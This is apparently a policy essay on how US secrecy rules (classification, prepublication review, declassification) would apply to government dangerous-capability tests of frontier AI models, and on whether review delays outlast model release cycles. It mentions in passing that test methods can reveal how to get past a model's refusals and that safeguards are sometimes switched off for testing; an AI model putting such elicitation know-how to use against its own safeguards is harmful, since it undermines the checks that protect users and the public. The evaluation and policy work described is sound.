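# Government secrecy review and the speed of frontier AI releases

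## How findings about AI models come under secrecy rules

Frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time, can help people write software, plan experiments and look for weak points in computer networks, but attackers can use the same abilities. AI companies and governments therefore test new models for dangerous capabilities, often before release. A government that runs or joins such a test has to decide who may read the result. In the United States, that decision can fall under a secrecy system that mainly protects military plans, intelligence sources and weapons information. Developers keep replacing their models, so officials have limited time to decide while the tested model still matters. Whether they can do so depends a good deal on what the result contains and whose information it is.

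### What a test establishes

In a dangerous-capability test, people give a model tasks that stand in for steps toward serious harm, such as finding a software flaw or planning a chemical synthesis. The testers first pick a threat, for instance a novice who wants to make a toxic agent. They write or choose tasks that such a person would struggle with, and decide which prompts to use, which tools to give the model and whether to switch off its safeguards. Then they run the tasks, grade the answers and compare the results with human experts' scores. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting template for chemical and biological tests, has a field for nearly all these choices, including the number and format of the questions, the model version and the margin of error on the score.

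A finding has up to five parts: the score, the version of the model tested, the test items, the method used to draw out the capability, and any secret information about real threats used to design the test.

Different parts of an evaluation can have different readers. In October 2026 the data company Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale built it with the government's main testing body for commercial models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was renamed CAISSI that autumn. FedScoop reported in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which generally got half the questions right, with the best near 67%. Those results are public, but Scale keeps the questions private because, it said, models learn widely distributed tests, which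 makes the scores unreliable.

The parts also pose different national security risks, which is another reason to treat them separately. An attacker could use a high score to choose which model to try. Test items may contain dangerous knowledge, and a description of the method may explain how to get past a model's refusals. The threat information could be the most sensitive part, because it may reveal how a nuclear weapon works or what a government knows about an enemy's plans.

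### How officials classify information

The general rules come from the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which President Obama signed in December of that year. It was still the operative order in 2026. The Congressional Research Service (2025) used it in an overview of declassification procedures, and the federal rule for contractors, in its text of 20 July 2026, applies it throughout. Reform was still at the planning stage that spring: the Public Interest Declassification Board, in its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026), put modernization of the system among its priorities for the year ahead. (The board advises the President and Congress on secrecy.)

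Original classification is the first decision that a piece of information is a national security secret. An official may take it only when four conditions hold:

1. The official has the authority to classify. The President, the Vice President and designated agency heads have it, and others can receive it by written delegation.
2. The government owns the information, produced it, had it produced, or controls it.
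3. The information concerns at least one of eight listed subjects.
4. The official judges that unauthorized disclosure "reasonably could be expected to result in damage to the national security", and can identify or describe the damage.

Findings about AI models would fit under several entries on the list of subjects, though the list does not name AI. One covers scientific and technological matters that relate to national security. Another covers the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems and infrastructure, which seems broad enough to include a finding that a model can break into a power grid's software. A third covers the development, production or use of weapons of mass destruction.

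The rules also limit what can be classified. An official who has significant doubt about the need for secrecy must leave the information unclassified. Nobody may classify information to hide embarrassment or restrain competition, or classify basic research that has no clear relation to national security.

Information is classified as Confidential if its disclosure could be expected to cause damage, Secret if the damage could be serious, and Top Secret if it could be exceptionally grave. If there is real doubt about the level, the lower one applies.

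Derivative classification means marking a new document secret because it repeats information that an official has already classified. Staff who do this need training every two years but no classification authority of their own. They work from either a marked source document or a classification guide, which lists which facts on a subject are secret, at what level and for how long. An official authorized to classify information at the highest level in the guide must personally approve the guide.

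How an AI test result is classified can depend on whether a classification guide covers it. If a guide made every model's score on a certain hacking test Secret for ten years, an employee writing up a new score would mark the document Secret, with no further decision needed. Without such an entry or a classified source to copy from, someone has to make an original classification decision. An employee who lacks the authority to do so must protect the result in the meantime and promptly send it to an agency that has both the authority and an interest in the subject. That agency has 30 days to decide.

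Each original decision must also set a date or event that ends the secrecy, such as the close of a military operation. If the official cannot name one within ten years, the secrecy lasts ten years, or up to 25 if the official decides the information is sensitive enough. Information that would reveal a human source or the key design concepts of a weapon of mass destruction can stay secret for longer. A leak does not declassify information, but officials are supposed to declassify anything that no longer meets the standards, even before its end date.

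A document that draws on several classified sources is classified for the longest period set for any of them. For example, if a test report includes a score that an official classified for ten years and draws on an intelligence assessment classified for 25, the whole report is classified for 25 years.

Under the rules, authors must mark which portions of a document are secret, and whenever practicable they should move a small secret portion into a classified addendum so that the rest can circulate. A score could then be released while the test items stayed in the addendum. But officials may also classify a compilation, which is a set of individually harmless facts that together reveal something new and damaging. A table that matched individual scores to individual attack techniques might qualify.

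### Whose information it is

The second of the four conditions, that the government owns, produces or controls the information, largely determines which AI findings can become secret.

If a developer tests its own model with its own questions on its own computers, the government did not produce the finding and does not own or control it, so no official can classify it under the executive order, however alarming it is. A more detailed rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Classification*, applies to companies that do classified work for the government and covers information they originate outside a classified contract. This information is eligible for classification only if it incorporates classified material to which the contractor already had access and the government wholly or partly owns the information, produced it, had it produced or controls it. A contractor that suspects a new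 result should be classified must protect it as though it were and submit it to an interested agency for a ruling. The contractor may usually keep marking the result as company property while it waits.

An agency that thinks a company's information is dangerous, but has no jurisdiction over it, can only try to persuade the company to protect it. NASA's rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, under *Proprietary information*, cover cases where the agency rejects a company's proposal but would have classified it if it had been under government jurisdiction. Staff should then tell the company why it makes sense to safeguard the information, unless the explanation is itself too sensitive to share.

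When a developer sends its test report to an agency, it is unclear whether the agency then controls the information, because the order does not define "control." The copy in the agency's files arguably meets the condition. The developer's own copy seems to fall outside it, at least as long as the developer wrote the report for its own purposes and put no classified material into it.

Most of the hard cases arise in joint tests. In May 2026, NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to government tests of their models before release (*CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often hand over versions with reduced or no safeguards, evaluators from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow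 testing in classified environments.

In a test of this kind, the five parts of the finding can have different owners. The model belongs to the developer. Questions that government scientists wrote and scores that government staff produced clearly meet the condition, and an official could classify them. A prompting method that the developer's engineers devised for their own use and lent to the testers probably does not meet it. If they had devised it at the agency's request, it might count as information produced for the government. The contract or agreement behind the test therefore matters as much as the executive order, and officials may be able to classify more of the findings from one test than from another that looks identical from the outside.

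A document that contains another agency's classified information may have to go to that agency before release, a step called referral. A stronger rule applies if the United States runs a test under an arrangement with another government that requires confidentiality. The results then count as foreign government information, and officials presume that unauthorized disclosure would do damage.

Some tests of AI models are secret by design. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 directed agencies to build a "classified benchmarking process" for their cyber capabilities, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026).

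### Nuclear tests and Restricted Data

Nuclear information falls under a separate law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which the executive order expressly leaves in place. The act's main category is Restricted Data. The implementing regulation, *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), in the Code of Federal Regulations, defines it as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (essentially the material that fuels bombs and reactors), and on the use of that material to produce energy. The definition excludes data that the government has declassified or formally moved out of the category.

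Ordinary national security information becomes secret only when an official classifies it. New information that fits the definition of Restricted Data is instead presumed secret from the moment it exists, until the director of the Department of Energy's Office of Classification rules on it. Restricted Data has no end date and is exempt from the automatic declassification that applies to other old secrets.

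Specialists often call such information "born secret", but the phrase doesn't fully fit private work. When a person in the United States generates nuclear information without a government contract, the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy must determine in writing whether it is Restricted Data, and neither may delegate the task. The section of the Code of Federal Regulations that begins *Can information generated by private entities* also requires the department to announce the determination in the Federal Register, though it need not reveal any details. The requirement of government ownership or control, which shields a developer's own cyber or biology test, therefore may not protect a nuclear one. If a company's model produced a working nuclear weapon design during an in-house test, the government could make that output secret without owning or controlling it.

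When the government tests AI models for nuclear risks, the results can themselves reveal secrets. President Biden's *Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* told the Department of Energy to develop rapid, systematic testing of models for nuclear and radiological risks, with classified and unclassified tests, "including using restricted data and relevant classified threat information". The answer key to a classified test is secret. Marking a model's answer correct confirms a fact about weapons, so even a table of right and wrong answers could reveal something secret if the questions were known. An overall score would reveal much less.

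### Prepublication review

A finding may need government review before publication even if nobody has classified it. This prepublication review checks a text for secrets, and the duty to submit a text depends on who wrote it, whatever the subject. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *PrePublication Review* applies the requirement to all current and former personnel who signed the agency's nondisclosure agreement, including contractors and interns. Their obligation to protect classified information lasts for life. The texts covered include technical papers, slides, blog posts, interviews and novels.

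An engineer at an AI company who has never signed such an agreement does not have to submit drafts to any agency, but a colleague who once worked in intelligence, or who signed one to join a classified test, may well have to, even for a paper based on public data. The executive order lets people with authorized access challenge a classification they think is improper, and lets the public request declassification. Neither procedure covers documents that an author must submit for prepublication review under a nondisclosure agreement, so authors depend on whatever appeal the reviewing agency offers.

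### The argument in five premises

The case against using this system for AI findings goes as follows.

1. Secrecy decisions take months.
2. Developers ship successors to their models within weeks or months.
3. A finding loses its use once a successor ships.
4. The decision therefore reaches the people who need the finding too late.
5. The government cannot make the process faster.

If all five are true, secrecy processes built for weapons programmes cannot make timely decisions about AI findings.

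The argument depends on two intervals. The reporting lag, *R*, is the time from the end of a test to the day a given audience receives the finding. The second interval, *S*, is the time from the end of the test to supersession, when a successor replaces the tested model as its developer's most capable released model. The finding arrives too late, in the sense of the fourth premise, when *R* is greater than *S* and the third premise is true.

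The first two premises do not establish which interval is longer. If a decision takes two months and the successor arrives after six months, both premises are true as worded and the finding still arrives in time. The argument needs durations for each audience, because *R* may be a few days for an official with a clearance and years for the public. The fourth premise does not apply to an audience that can read the finding without waiting for a secrecy decision.

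The third premise may also be true of one part of a finding and false of another. For example, a score applies only to one version of one model, but testers can reuse the same questions on the next. Without the fifth premise, the argument would show only that current staffing and rules make the process slow. The fifth premise extends the argument to what any such process could ever do.

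## How long secrecy decisions take

The government makes three kinds of secrecy decisions: whether to classify information, whether to clear a text for publication, and whether to declassify something already secret. The time they take varies so much that an average, or a general estimate of "months", would mean little. An employee with a classification guide can mark a document Secret in seconds, while a member of the public who requests its release may wait nearly a decade.

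### Deciding to classify

An official who holds original classification authority can classify a test result on the day it arrives. The 30-day limit in section 1.3(e) of the White House order applies only when someone without that authority produces the information, such as a contractor running a test for an agency. That person must send the information in "promptly", but the order sets no fixed deadline for this, so the whole step could take somewhat more than a month.

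The section has no provision for an agency that misses the limit. The originator must protect the information until the agency decides, so the result is effectively secret from the first day, and a late decision prolongs the secrecy.

Most classification never involves this step, because someone copies a marking from a guide or an older document. In 2017, the last year with government-wide counts, agencies reported 49 million of these derivative decisions and 58,501 original ones. Lauren Harper cites the counts in *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, a September 2026 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University. They amount to about 134,000 derivative decisions a day, or roughly 840 for every original one. The ratio is rough because the agencies' data were so poor that the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO),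 which supervises the system from within the National Archives, stopped publishing the totals. The counts don't include how long each decision took, but at that volume most derivative decisions must be close to instant.

A guide gives a quick answer only if it clearly covers the question. In fiscal 2024 ISOO reviewed nine guides line by line and found faults in eight, according to its *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025). The guides came from the Commerce Department, the State Department and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Three gave no specific reasons for secrecy or left the decision to whoever was using the guide. Two did not state which secrecy level applied to each element of information. CAISI is part of NIST, which is part of Commerce, but ISOO did not break the faults down by department.

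New subjects are the harder problem. Agencies must add original decisions to their guides "on a timely basis" and review the guides periodically. The order gave them two years for the first full review but left the timing of updates to implementing directives, so it sets no deadline itself for adding a new kind of fact, such as a model's score on a hacking test. Until a guide covers that fact, an official who may be out of practice has to decide. At one agency that ISOO inspected, none of the four officials with original authority had made a classification or declassification decision in nearly 15 years.

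Fast marking is also error-prone. ISOO sampled 161 classified documents at five agencies that year and found errors or discrepancies in 34% of them, most often a missing list of sources. In a memo of 5 October 2026, Deputy Secretary of War Steve Feinberg blamed outdated procedures for incorrect classifications that restrict access to useful data, according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. He ordered a trial of AI-aided tools, with a limited version due within 180 days. The tools could become the department's single reference for original classification decisions.

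Correcting a wrong marking takes much longer than making one. A cleared employee who thinks a test score should not be secret can challenge the decision inside the agency and then appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, a group of senior officials from several departments. The panel's rules, which CustomsMobile reprints, allow this appeal if the agency has not replied in writing within 120 days, or within 90 days of an internal appeal. An employee who got no useful answer at either stage could wait 210 days before reaching the panel. In fiscal 2024 the panel received only one such appeal, from someone at the National Security Agency (NSA), and decided it that year. It upheld the secrecy but told the agency to mark the sensitive portions more finely.

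### Clearing a text for publication

The official timelines for prepublication review are also fairly short. *Timothy Edgar v. Avril Haines* (2021), a U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit ruling in a lawsuit by five former government employees against the system, describes the rules of four agencies. The CIA's general rule is to finish within 30 days, though it warns that long or complex texts may take longer. The NSA has a goal of 25 days. The Defense Department advises authors to submit papers and articles at least 10 working days before publication, and books at least 30 working days before. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the intelligence agencies, has a target that applies "as priorities and resources allow". All four may refer a text to other agencies.

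The recorded times, mostly for books, are much longer. Some became public when the American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight Institute obtained government documents through a separate records lawsuit. The Intercept's *Widespread Censorship of Former Government Employees Violates the First Amendment, Lawsuit Says* describes the documents, which include a draft inspector general's report on the CIA. In the table below, the times for the first two memoirs and the CIA average come from that article. The plaintiffs in *Edgar* alleged the other times, according to the court's account.

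| Text | Reviewing agencies, where known | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Hillary Clinton's memoir | | 7 weeks |
| James Comey's memoir | | 8 weeks |
| Melvin Goodman's earlier books | CIA | usually under 2 months |
| Timothy Edgar, *Beyond Snowden* | ODNI, CIA, NSA | about 3 months |
| Richard Immerman, *The Hidden Hand* | ODNI, CIA | about 6 months |
| Mark Fallon, *Unjustifiable Means* | Defense Department | about 7 months |
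| Melvin Goodman, *Whistleblower at the CIA* | CIA | 11 months |
| Average book-length manuscript | CIA | about a year |

The last row should carry the most weight because its average includes authors who never went to court. People who sue over delay are likely to have had bad experiences, so their cases could exaggerate the problem. The average also fits a later report by the Knight First Amendment Institute, which said in March 2022 that the CIA was estimating more than a year for books. The institute represented the plaintiffs and wanted the rules changed, but the estimate was the agency's own. On either figure, the CIA was taking about twelve times as long as its general rule of 30 days.

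The first decision may not be final. Immerman appealed the cuts the reviewers asked for and eventually published roughly 80% of the material they had originally struck out. Appeals usually have no timetable. ODNI promised to decide them "as time and resources allow", according to the Knight Institute, and the Defense Department "as quickly as possible".

The plaintiffs in *Edgar* argued, among other objections, that a review without binding deadlines violates the First Amendment. They lost in the district court and again in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit in June 2021. The appeals court applied a lenient test, which the Supreme Court had used for a former CIA officer in 1980, and held that the system was a reasonable way to protect secrets. It accepted that a slow review could delay speech until "its only relevance was to historians". But the plaintiffs had challenged the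 rules as a whole rather than any single delay. The rules contained target times, and the complaint named only a few books whose reviews had allegedly taken too long. The court expressly left open whether those reviews had been too slow.

The ruling shows that an author has little hope of forcing the agencies to adopt firm targets by challenging the system in general. An author with one badly delayed paper might have a better case, although the paper could be out of date by the time a court heard the case. The ruling does not show that the agencies meet their existing targets.

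### What the newer directive changed

Reform of prepublication review came late, through the executive branch. In May 2017 the congressional intelligence committees told the Director of National Intelligence to write a common policy for all the intelligence agencies by October 2018. The policy still had not appeared in March 2022, when the Knight Institute complained about the delay. Just Security's *The New Intelligence Community Directive on Prepublication Review* praises much of the directive that eventually followed but criticizes its lack of a hard deadline.

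The directive narrowed what people have to submit. Several agencies had wanted to see almost anything that touched on their work or on national security. Under the new standard, a person must submit a text only if a fully informed person with access to the classified intelligence "might reasonably" think the text contains or derives from it. Other critics objected that no author is ever fully informed. An engineer who once had a clearance and now writes about a model's general coding ability would have a stronger case for not submitting the paper, which would avoid the wait for review.

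For texts that need review, the directive told agencies to aim for 30 business days, or 90 days for books and other long manuscripts. An agency that wants another agency's opinion should send the text on within 10 business days, or 15 for a long one. The second agency should try to answer within 15 business days, or 45 days for a long text. If every agency met these targets and the referrals went out together, a short paper would spend at most 25 business days on referral. That would leave the first agency five business days to write a single reply, so the author would have it in six weeks.

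None of these figures is binding. When a review passes 30 business days, the agency has to tell the author why and send an update every four weeks, but the review can continue indefinitely. Just Security noted that some agencies already had stricter deadlines than the directive's targets and routinely missed them without consequence.

Record-keeping may be the more useful change. Agencies must log when each text arrived, where they referred it and when they gave a final answer. They must send the data to ODNI every year, and ODNI must oversee an audit of each agency at least once every five years. Before these requirements, outsiders struggled to find even basic statistics, and many agencies did not have them either, judging by the replies to the Knight Institute's records requests.

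### Whether books are a fair guide

The year spent reviewing a memoir could be a poor guide to how long an AI test report would take, since the report might run to only 20 pages. A reviewer has to read the whole text and check each doubtful statement against what is already public, and a former spy's memoir contains a great many doubtful statements. The judges in *Edgar* made a related point when they noted that the complaint listed only book-length manuscripts.

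For shorter texts, most available figures are targets: 10 working days for a paper at the Defense Department, 25 days at the NSA, and 30 business days under the directive. The directive required agencies to handle very short, urgent texts "as expeditiously as practicable". The evidence that agencies miss these targets is thin. The Knight Institute wrote that reviews often take weeks or even months, and that articles, blog posts and books come out after the debate has moved on. Fallon alleged that he had turned down offers to write op-eds and articles, partly because of potential delays. Neither statement gives a typical time for a paper.

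Scaling the CIA's average by length would give about five weeks for a 10,000-word report, assuming a 100,000-word book takes a year. The review may be faster if reviewers take short texts out of turn. It may also be slower, because a report waits in the same queue as a book, and an agency that receives it on referral has to find an expert whatever its length. A technical report can also be dense with facts that need checking. One table that matches scores to attack methods could take a reviewer longer than a chapter about office politics.

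Reviewing a short report that stays within one agency takes perhaps two to six weeks. A report on a cyber or weapons test would often contain information from several agencies, so its review could plausibly take a few months. Both estimates rest on targets and a few complaints, and good data from the agencies' logs could easily prove them wrong.

### Declassifying

The fastest way to end secrecy is for the official who classified the information to declassify it, which requires no application or waiting period. The executive order allows this while the official is still in the same post. The official's successor or a supervisor can also declassify the information if that person has original classification authority. Outsiders can't use this route, which may be why it gets little attention. Suppose an official classified a model's score in March and the developer retired the model in August.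 If the official concluded that the score could no longer do any damage, and no other agency had a stake in it, the official could release it the same day.

The order doesn't require the official to review the decision again in August, though. If the original decision set no earlier date, the score stays secret for ten years unless someone declassifies it sooner. An outsider can request a mandatory declassification review, in which the agency must examine a specific document and release whatever no longer qualifies for secrecy.

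A request made by this route can take about a year and a half to reach the appeals panel, even when the agency meets every time limit. The agency has one year to give a first decision, according to a notice on appeal procedures that ISOO (2026) issued in August. If it refuses, the requester can appeal within the agency, which has 180 days to respond. The case can then go to the appeals panel. If the agency misses either time limit, the requester can go to the panel directly.

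Several exceptions in the order would matter for AI findings. An agency can decline to review information it has already reviewed within the past two years, even if the developer has released several successor models since then. The procedure does not cover information that originated with the sitting President's White House staff. Intelligence agencies need not accept requests from anyone other than a citizen or permanent resident, so the NSA could refuse an AI company's request to declassify a finding about its own model, though one of the company's employees could probably make the request.

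Long waits build up at the panel. In fiscal 2024 it decided 14 appeals from mandatory reviews and closed another 44 because they were ineligible or the requesters had withdrawn them. It received 34 new appeals and had about 1,200 pending. Two of the decided cases concerned American involvement in Laos in 1961 (number 2014-030) and military intelligence about Iraq during the 1991 Gulf War (number 2015-002). If the case numbers give the year of filing, as they appear to, these cases had waited nine or ten years.

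Of the 33 documents in the 14 cases, the panel declassified 20 in full and six in part, and upheld the classification of the other seven. So the agencies had spent years withholding many documents that the panel found no reason to keep secret. The sample is small, and requesters presumably pursue the cases they expect to win.

With 58 cases leaving the docket in a year, a new appeal behind 1,200 others would wait about 20 years if the panel took cases in order of arrival. LLRX's *Unlocking History*, a study of the people who use the appeals process, notes that the panel instead weighs various factors when it chooses cases, which makes the actual wait harder to predict. The backlog had not visibly shrunk by August 2026, when ISOO's director put it at over 1,200 cases in ISOO's *Reforming the "Court of Last Resort" for Declassification Decisions* (2026). More than half of those cases were there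 because an agency had missed a deadline.

ISOO's new rules are meant to reduce the number of pending cases. Staff will look for cases whose outcome could settle many similar ones, and the panel will vote on whether to send undecided cases back to the agencies. If a case is sent back, an agency that missed its one-year deadline gets another year, starting when it receives notice of the return. Because that notice can take up to 30 days after the vote, a requester could wait 25 months for a first decision, plus the time the panel takes to vote.

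Experience with appeals suggests that shortening the limits without adding reviewers may only move cases from one queue to another. The LLRX study recommends that requesters wait two years instead of one before they may go straight to the panel, on the grounds that a year is too short for many agencies and the early appeals flood the panel.

### Why release is slower

Releasing information takes longer than classifying it, largely because more people have to agree. One official can make a fact secret, but a document that contains facts from four agencies usually needs a decision from all four before the public can see it. In an example from Harper, the State Department approves a document for release, but the CIA insists that it stay secret. She regards the referral of documents to other agencies as the main bottleneck in historical declassification. An agency that receives a document may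 refer parts of it to more agencies, each of which does its own review.

The default when a deadline passes without a decision also favours secrecy. Classified information stays classified until someone declassifies it, and an author who publishes without clearance risks penalties. So an agency that doesn't want a text published can wait rather than look for a secret in it.

In a case described by Just Security, an experienced reviewer and a colleague spent hundreds of hours on the memoir of John Bolton, President Trump's former national security adviser. The reviewer concluded that the revised text contained nothing classified, but White House officials told her not to issue a final decision. A political appointee with no experience of such work then began another review, and Bolton still had no answer even though the first review had in effect finished.

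Individual reviewers also have reasons to be slow. Officials can face sanctions if they fail to protect classified information, and a secret in a published paper is easy to trace to whoever approved it. When a review takes six months too long, the author suffers most of the harm. Targets without penalties do little to change these incentives, and a careful reviewer who is unsure about a paragraph will tend to consult one more agency.

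### Illustration: five referrals

Suppose a test report needs approval from five agencies and each takes 30 working days (the numbers are invented). If the agencies review the report one after another, the reviews take 150 working days, or about seven months. If the first office sends it to all five on the same day, they take 30 working days, or six weeks, with the same amount of work for the reviewers.

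With parallel referral, the author must wait for the slowest agency. If each of five agencies had an 80% chance of replying on time, independently of the others, the chance of all five doing so would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Someone must also know at the outset which agencies have a stake in the text. If one agency realizes during its review that a sixth should see the text, part of the process becomes serial again.

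### Illustration: a nearly full review office

The other large cause of delay is volume. In the 1980s President Reagan extended prepublication review to people with access to the most sensitive intelligence, then about 119,000 agency employees. By 2022 millions of former employees were under some kind of review requirement, more than 1.5% of the population by one estimate the Knight Institute cites. The declassification workload has also grown. The State Department told the Public Interest Declassification Board in 2024 that it had too many diplomatic cables for human reviewers to keep up with and had begun using AI to help sort them. An Air Force notice of August 2026 put the Pentagon's paper backlog at about 140 million pages. In a presentation, the appeals panel listed a small staff, budget limits and a growing backlog among its difficulties (ISCAP 2019).

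A little extra volume can cause a lot of extra delay, and simple queueing theory explains why. Take an office that handles one text at a time, in order of arrival. Call the average handling time *h*, and call the load *ρ*, the share of the office's capacity that incoming work uses up. A new text has to wait for those ahead of it and then for its own review. If *L* texts are in the office on average, its total time *T* is:

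T = L × h + h

In a steady state, *L* equals the number of texts that arrive each day multiplied by the number of days that each one stays. The arrivals per day multiplied by *h* are the load, so L × h = ρ × T. Substituting this gives T = ρT + h, and therefore:

T = h / (1 − ρ)

The formula assumes that texts arrive at random and that handling times vary widely around their average (strictly, that they follow an exponential distribution). Real offices will not match it exactly. With a handling time of two working days, it gives:

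| Load | Average time in the office |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 working days |
| 80% | 10 working days |
| 90% | 20 working days |
| 95% | 40 working days |
| 99% | 200 working days |

An office running at 99% of capacity would take most of a working year to review a text that needs two days of attention, because the text would spend nearly all of that time in the queue. The office's staff could be diligent and might truthfully tell an author that the review itself was quick.

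By the same formula, if the office at 95% load became 10% faster, its handling time would fall from 2 days to about 1.8 and its load to about 86%. The average time in the office would then drop from 40 working days to about 13. A modest increase in staff could therefore help more than it appears to, at least where an office is busy but still keeping up. The formula does not apply above 100% load, because the backlog keeps growing. It also does not describe the appeals panel, which closed more cases than it received in fiscal 2024 but had an enormous backlog of old ones.

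Senior officials pressed reviewers to review the Clinton and Comey memoirs quickly, according to emails from the records lawsuit, and the reviews took seven and eight weeks. The CIA's reviews take a year on average, but the comparison is loose because Clinton had run the State Department and Comey the FBI, and their books may have raised easier questions. The pressure may also have made the reviewers less careful. Even so, if an office can review a book in under two months when someone important wants it done, manuscripts probably spend much of the usual year waiting.

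## How long a finding stays current

An official who takes two months to clear a test result is too late only if the result is no longer useful by then. The argument's second premise is that developers release a model's successor within weeks or months, and its third is that a finding stops being useful once they do. The release record supports the second premise. The third is much weaker, because a successor makes some parts of a finding obsolete and barely affects others.

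### How often developers replace their best models

This section uses the Epoch Capabilities Index to judge when a new release supersedes a tested model. The index, maintained by the research group Epoch AI, combines more than 50 benchmarks into one score. The table below lists each model released by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google that set a new company record on the index from October 2025 to mid-June 2026.

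| Developer | Model | Released | Index score | Days until successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | 150.5 | 65 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 154.7 | 56 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 155.9 | 28 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 157.9 | 49 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 161.3 | none by mid-June |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 149.6 | 73 |
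| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 155.6 | 70 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | 156.3 | 42 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 158.3 | 12 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 161.0 | none by mid-June |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.4 | 93 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 155.1 | none by mid-June |

The nine completed intervals have a median of 56 days, or eight weeks. This figure depends on which models count as successors. GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025, is not counted because it scored slightly below GPT-5 Pro. Including it would cut the median to six and a half weeks. Leaving out Fable 5 and GPT-5.3 Codex, a specialist programming model, would raise the median to ten weeks.

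Fable 5 could arguably be left out, because Anthropic disabled it for all customers within weeks of its release. The US government had ordered the company to keep foreign nationals from using it, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). Opus 4.8 then presumably became the company's best generally available model again, so a finding about that model would have gone out of date and become current again within a month.

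The median also leaves out models that did not yet have a successor, which makes the pace look a little faster than it was. Gemini 3.1 Pro had gone nearly four months without one by mid-June. Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash in May, but it does not count as a successor because it scored a fraction of a point lower.

Epoch AI has also measured how long each model leads the whole field. GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models held the lead, starting with Claude 3 Opus, for a median of about seven weeks. The longest of those leads, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days. A lead ends when any company releases a better model, so its length shows how soon a statement about "the best model available" goes out of date. Epoch counts a change of leader even when the rise in estimated score is within the margin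 of error. Several of the leads would last moderately longer if it counted only clear improvements.

The gain from one model to the next is often small. In the table, the median gain is about two points, and Opus 4.7 beat Opus 4.6 by less than one. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for a single recent model spans about ten points. Over several releases the gains add up, and another Epoch AI analysis found that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. A two-month-old score may therefore still be a fair guide to a model's successor, though a year-old score probably won't be.

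### How much time that leaves for a review

The period *S* runs from the end of the test to supersession, so it equals the release interval only if the testers finish on release day. If they finish a month earlier, as they can when a developer shares an unreleased model, *S* is a month longer than the release interval.

Testing after release has the opposite effect. A test that ended on a randomly chosen day within the nine completed intervals would have had an average of 32 days left before the successor arrived. (This is the sum of the squared intervals, 31,332, divided by twice their sum, 976. Long intervals count for more because a random day is more likely to fall in one.)

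A short report that needs two to six weeks of review inside one agency would usually come out before the tested model's successor if testing ended by release day, but often after the successor if testing ended later. A report that needs several months of review by several agencies would usually come out after the successor, unless testing ended well before release.

The second premise is therefore true, and when reviews are slow, it is enough to make *R* greater than *S*. How much this matters depends on what the reader wanted to learn from the finding.

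### What outlasts the tested model

Suppose government testers find in March that a model can take over a small company's network in three of ten attempts, and the developer releases a successor in May. The 30% score applies to the model tested in March, and is only a rough guide to what the successor can do until the testers repeat the test on it.

The underlying capability usually carries over to the next model, though. Training a model to be better at programming and long tasks is unlikely to make it worse at breaking into networks, so the successor can probably do at least what the March result showed. That might be precise enough for an official deciding whether to warn power companies.

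A finding may not hold as a minimum if the developer deliberately removes a capability or releases a restricted version. The Associated Press described Fable 5 as a limited version of Anthropic's more advanced Mythos model. A result for Mythos would therefore show what an attacker might do with a stolen copy, but not what an ordinary customer could do with Fable.

A finding that a model lacks a dangerous capability goes out of date faster than a finding that it has one. If the March model had failed all ten attempts, the testers could not infer that the May model would fail too. A government therefore takes a greater risk by relying on an old all-clear than by relying on an old warning.

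The test items can stay useful for several generations of models, and reusing them makes the scores comparable. Items lose value when they leak into training data or when the best models solve nearly all of them, though they can still be useful for testing weaker models.

A method for drawing out a capability may last about as long, since testers can often adapt a set of tools or a way of dividing up a task to a new model. How long threat information stays current does not necessarily depend on AI releases. If an intelligence report describes how a particular group tries to obtain a toxin, it becomes obsolete when the group's plans change, which may take years. Officials may have good reason to keep that information secret long after they could release the score.

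Published weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned, are a special case because anyone can keep a copy. DeepSeek published the weights of its V4 Pro model in April 2026, according to Epoch AI. Most users may move to a successor, but the developer cannot remove existing copies. A finding about what those weights can do remains true of every copy, and a safeguard the developer adds later protects only people who choose to install it.

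A finding about a closed model can also become more relevant with time. Since January 2026, open-weight models have trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index. When they catch up, anyone with enough computing power can use a capability that one company could previously restrict.

The third premise is therefore false as a general claim, but it holds for exact scores, negative results and, in a different way, weaknesses in safeguards.

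### When an old finding overstates the risk

A safeguard is whatever stops a user from getting harmful help that the model could otherwise give. Developers can fix a weak safeguard without releasing a new model. After the fix, an earlier finding that the safeguard was weak makes the product look more dangerous than it is.

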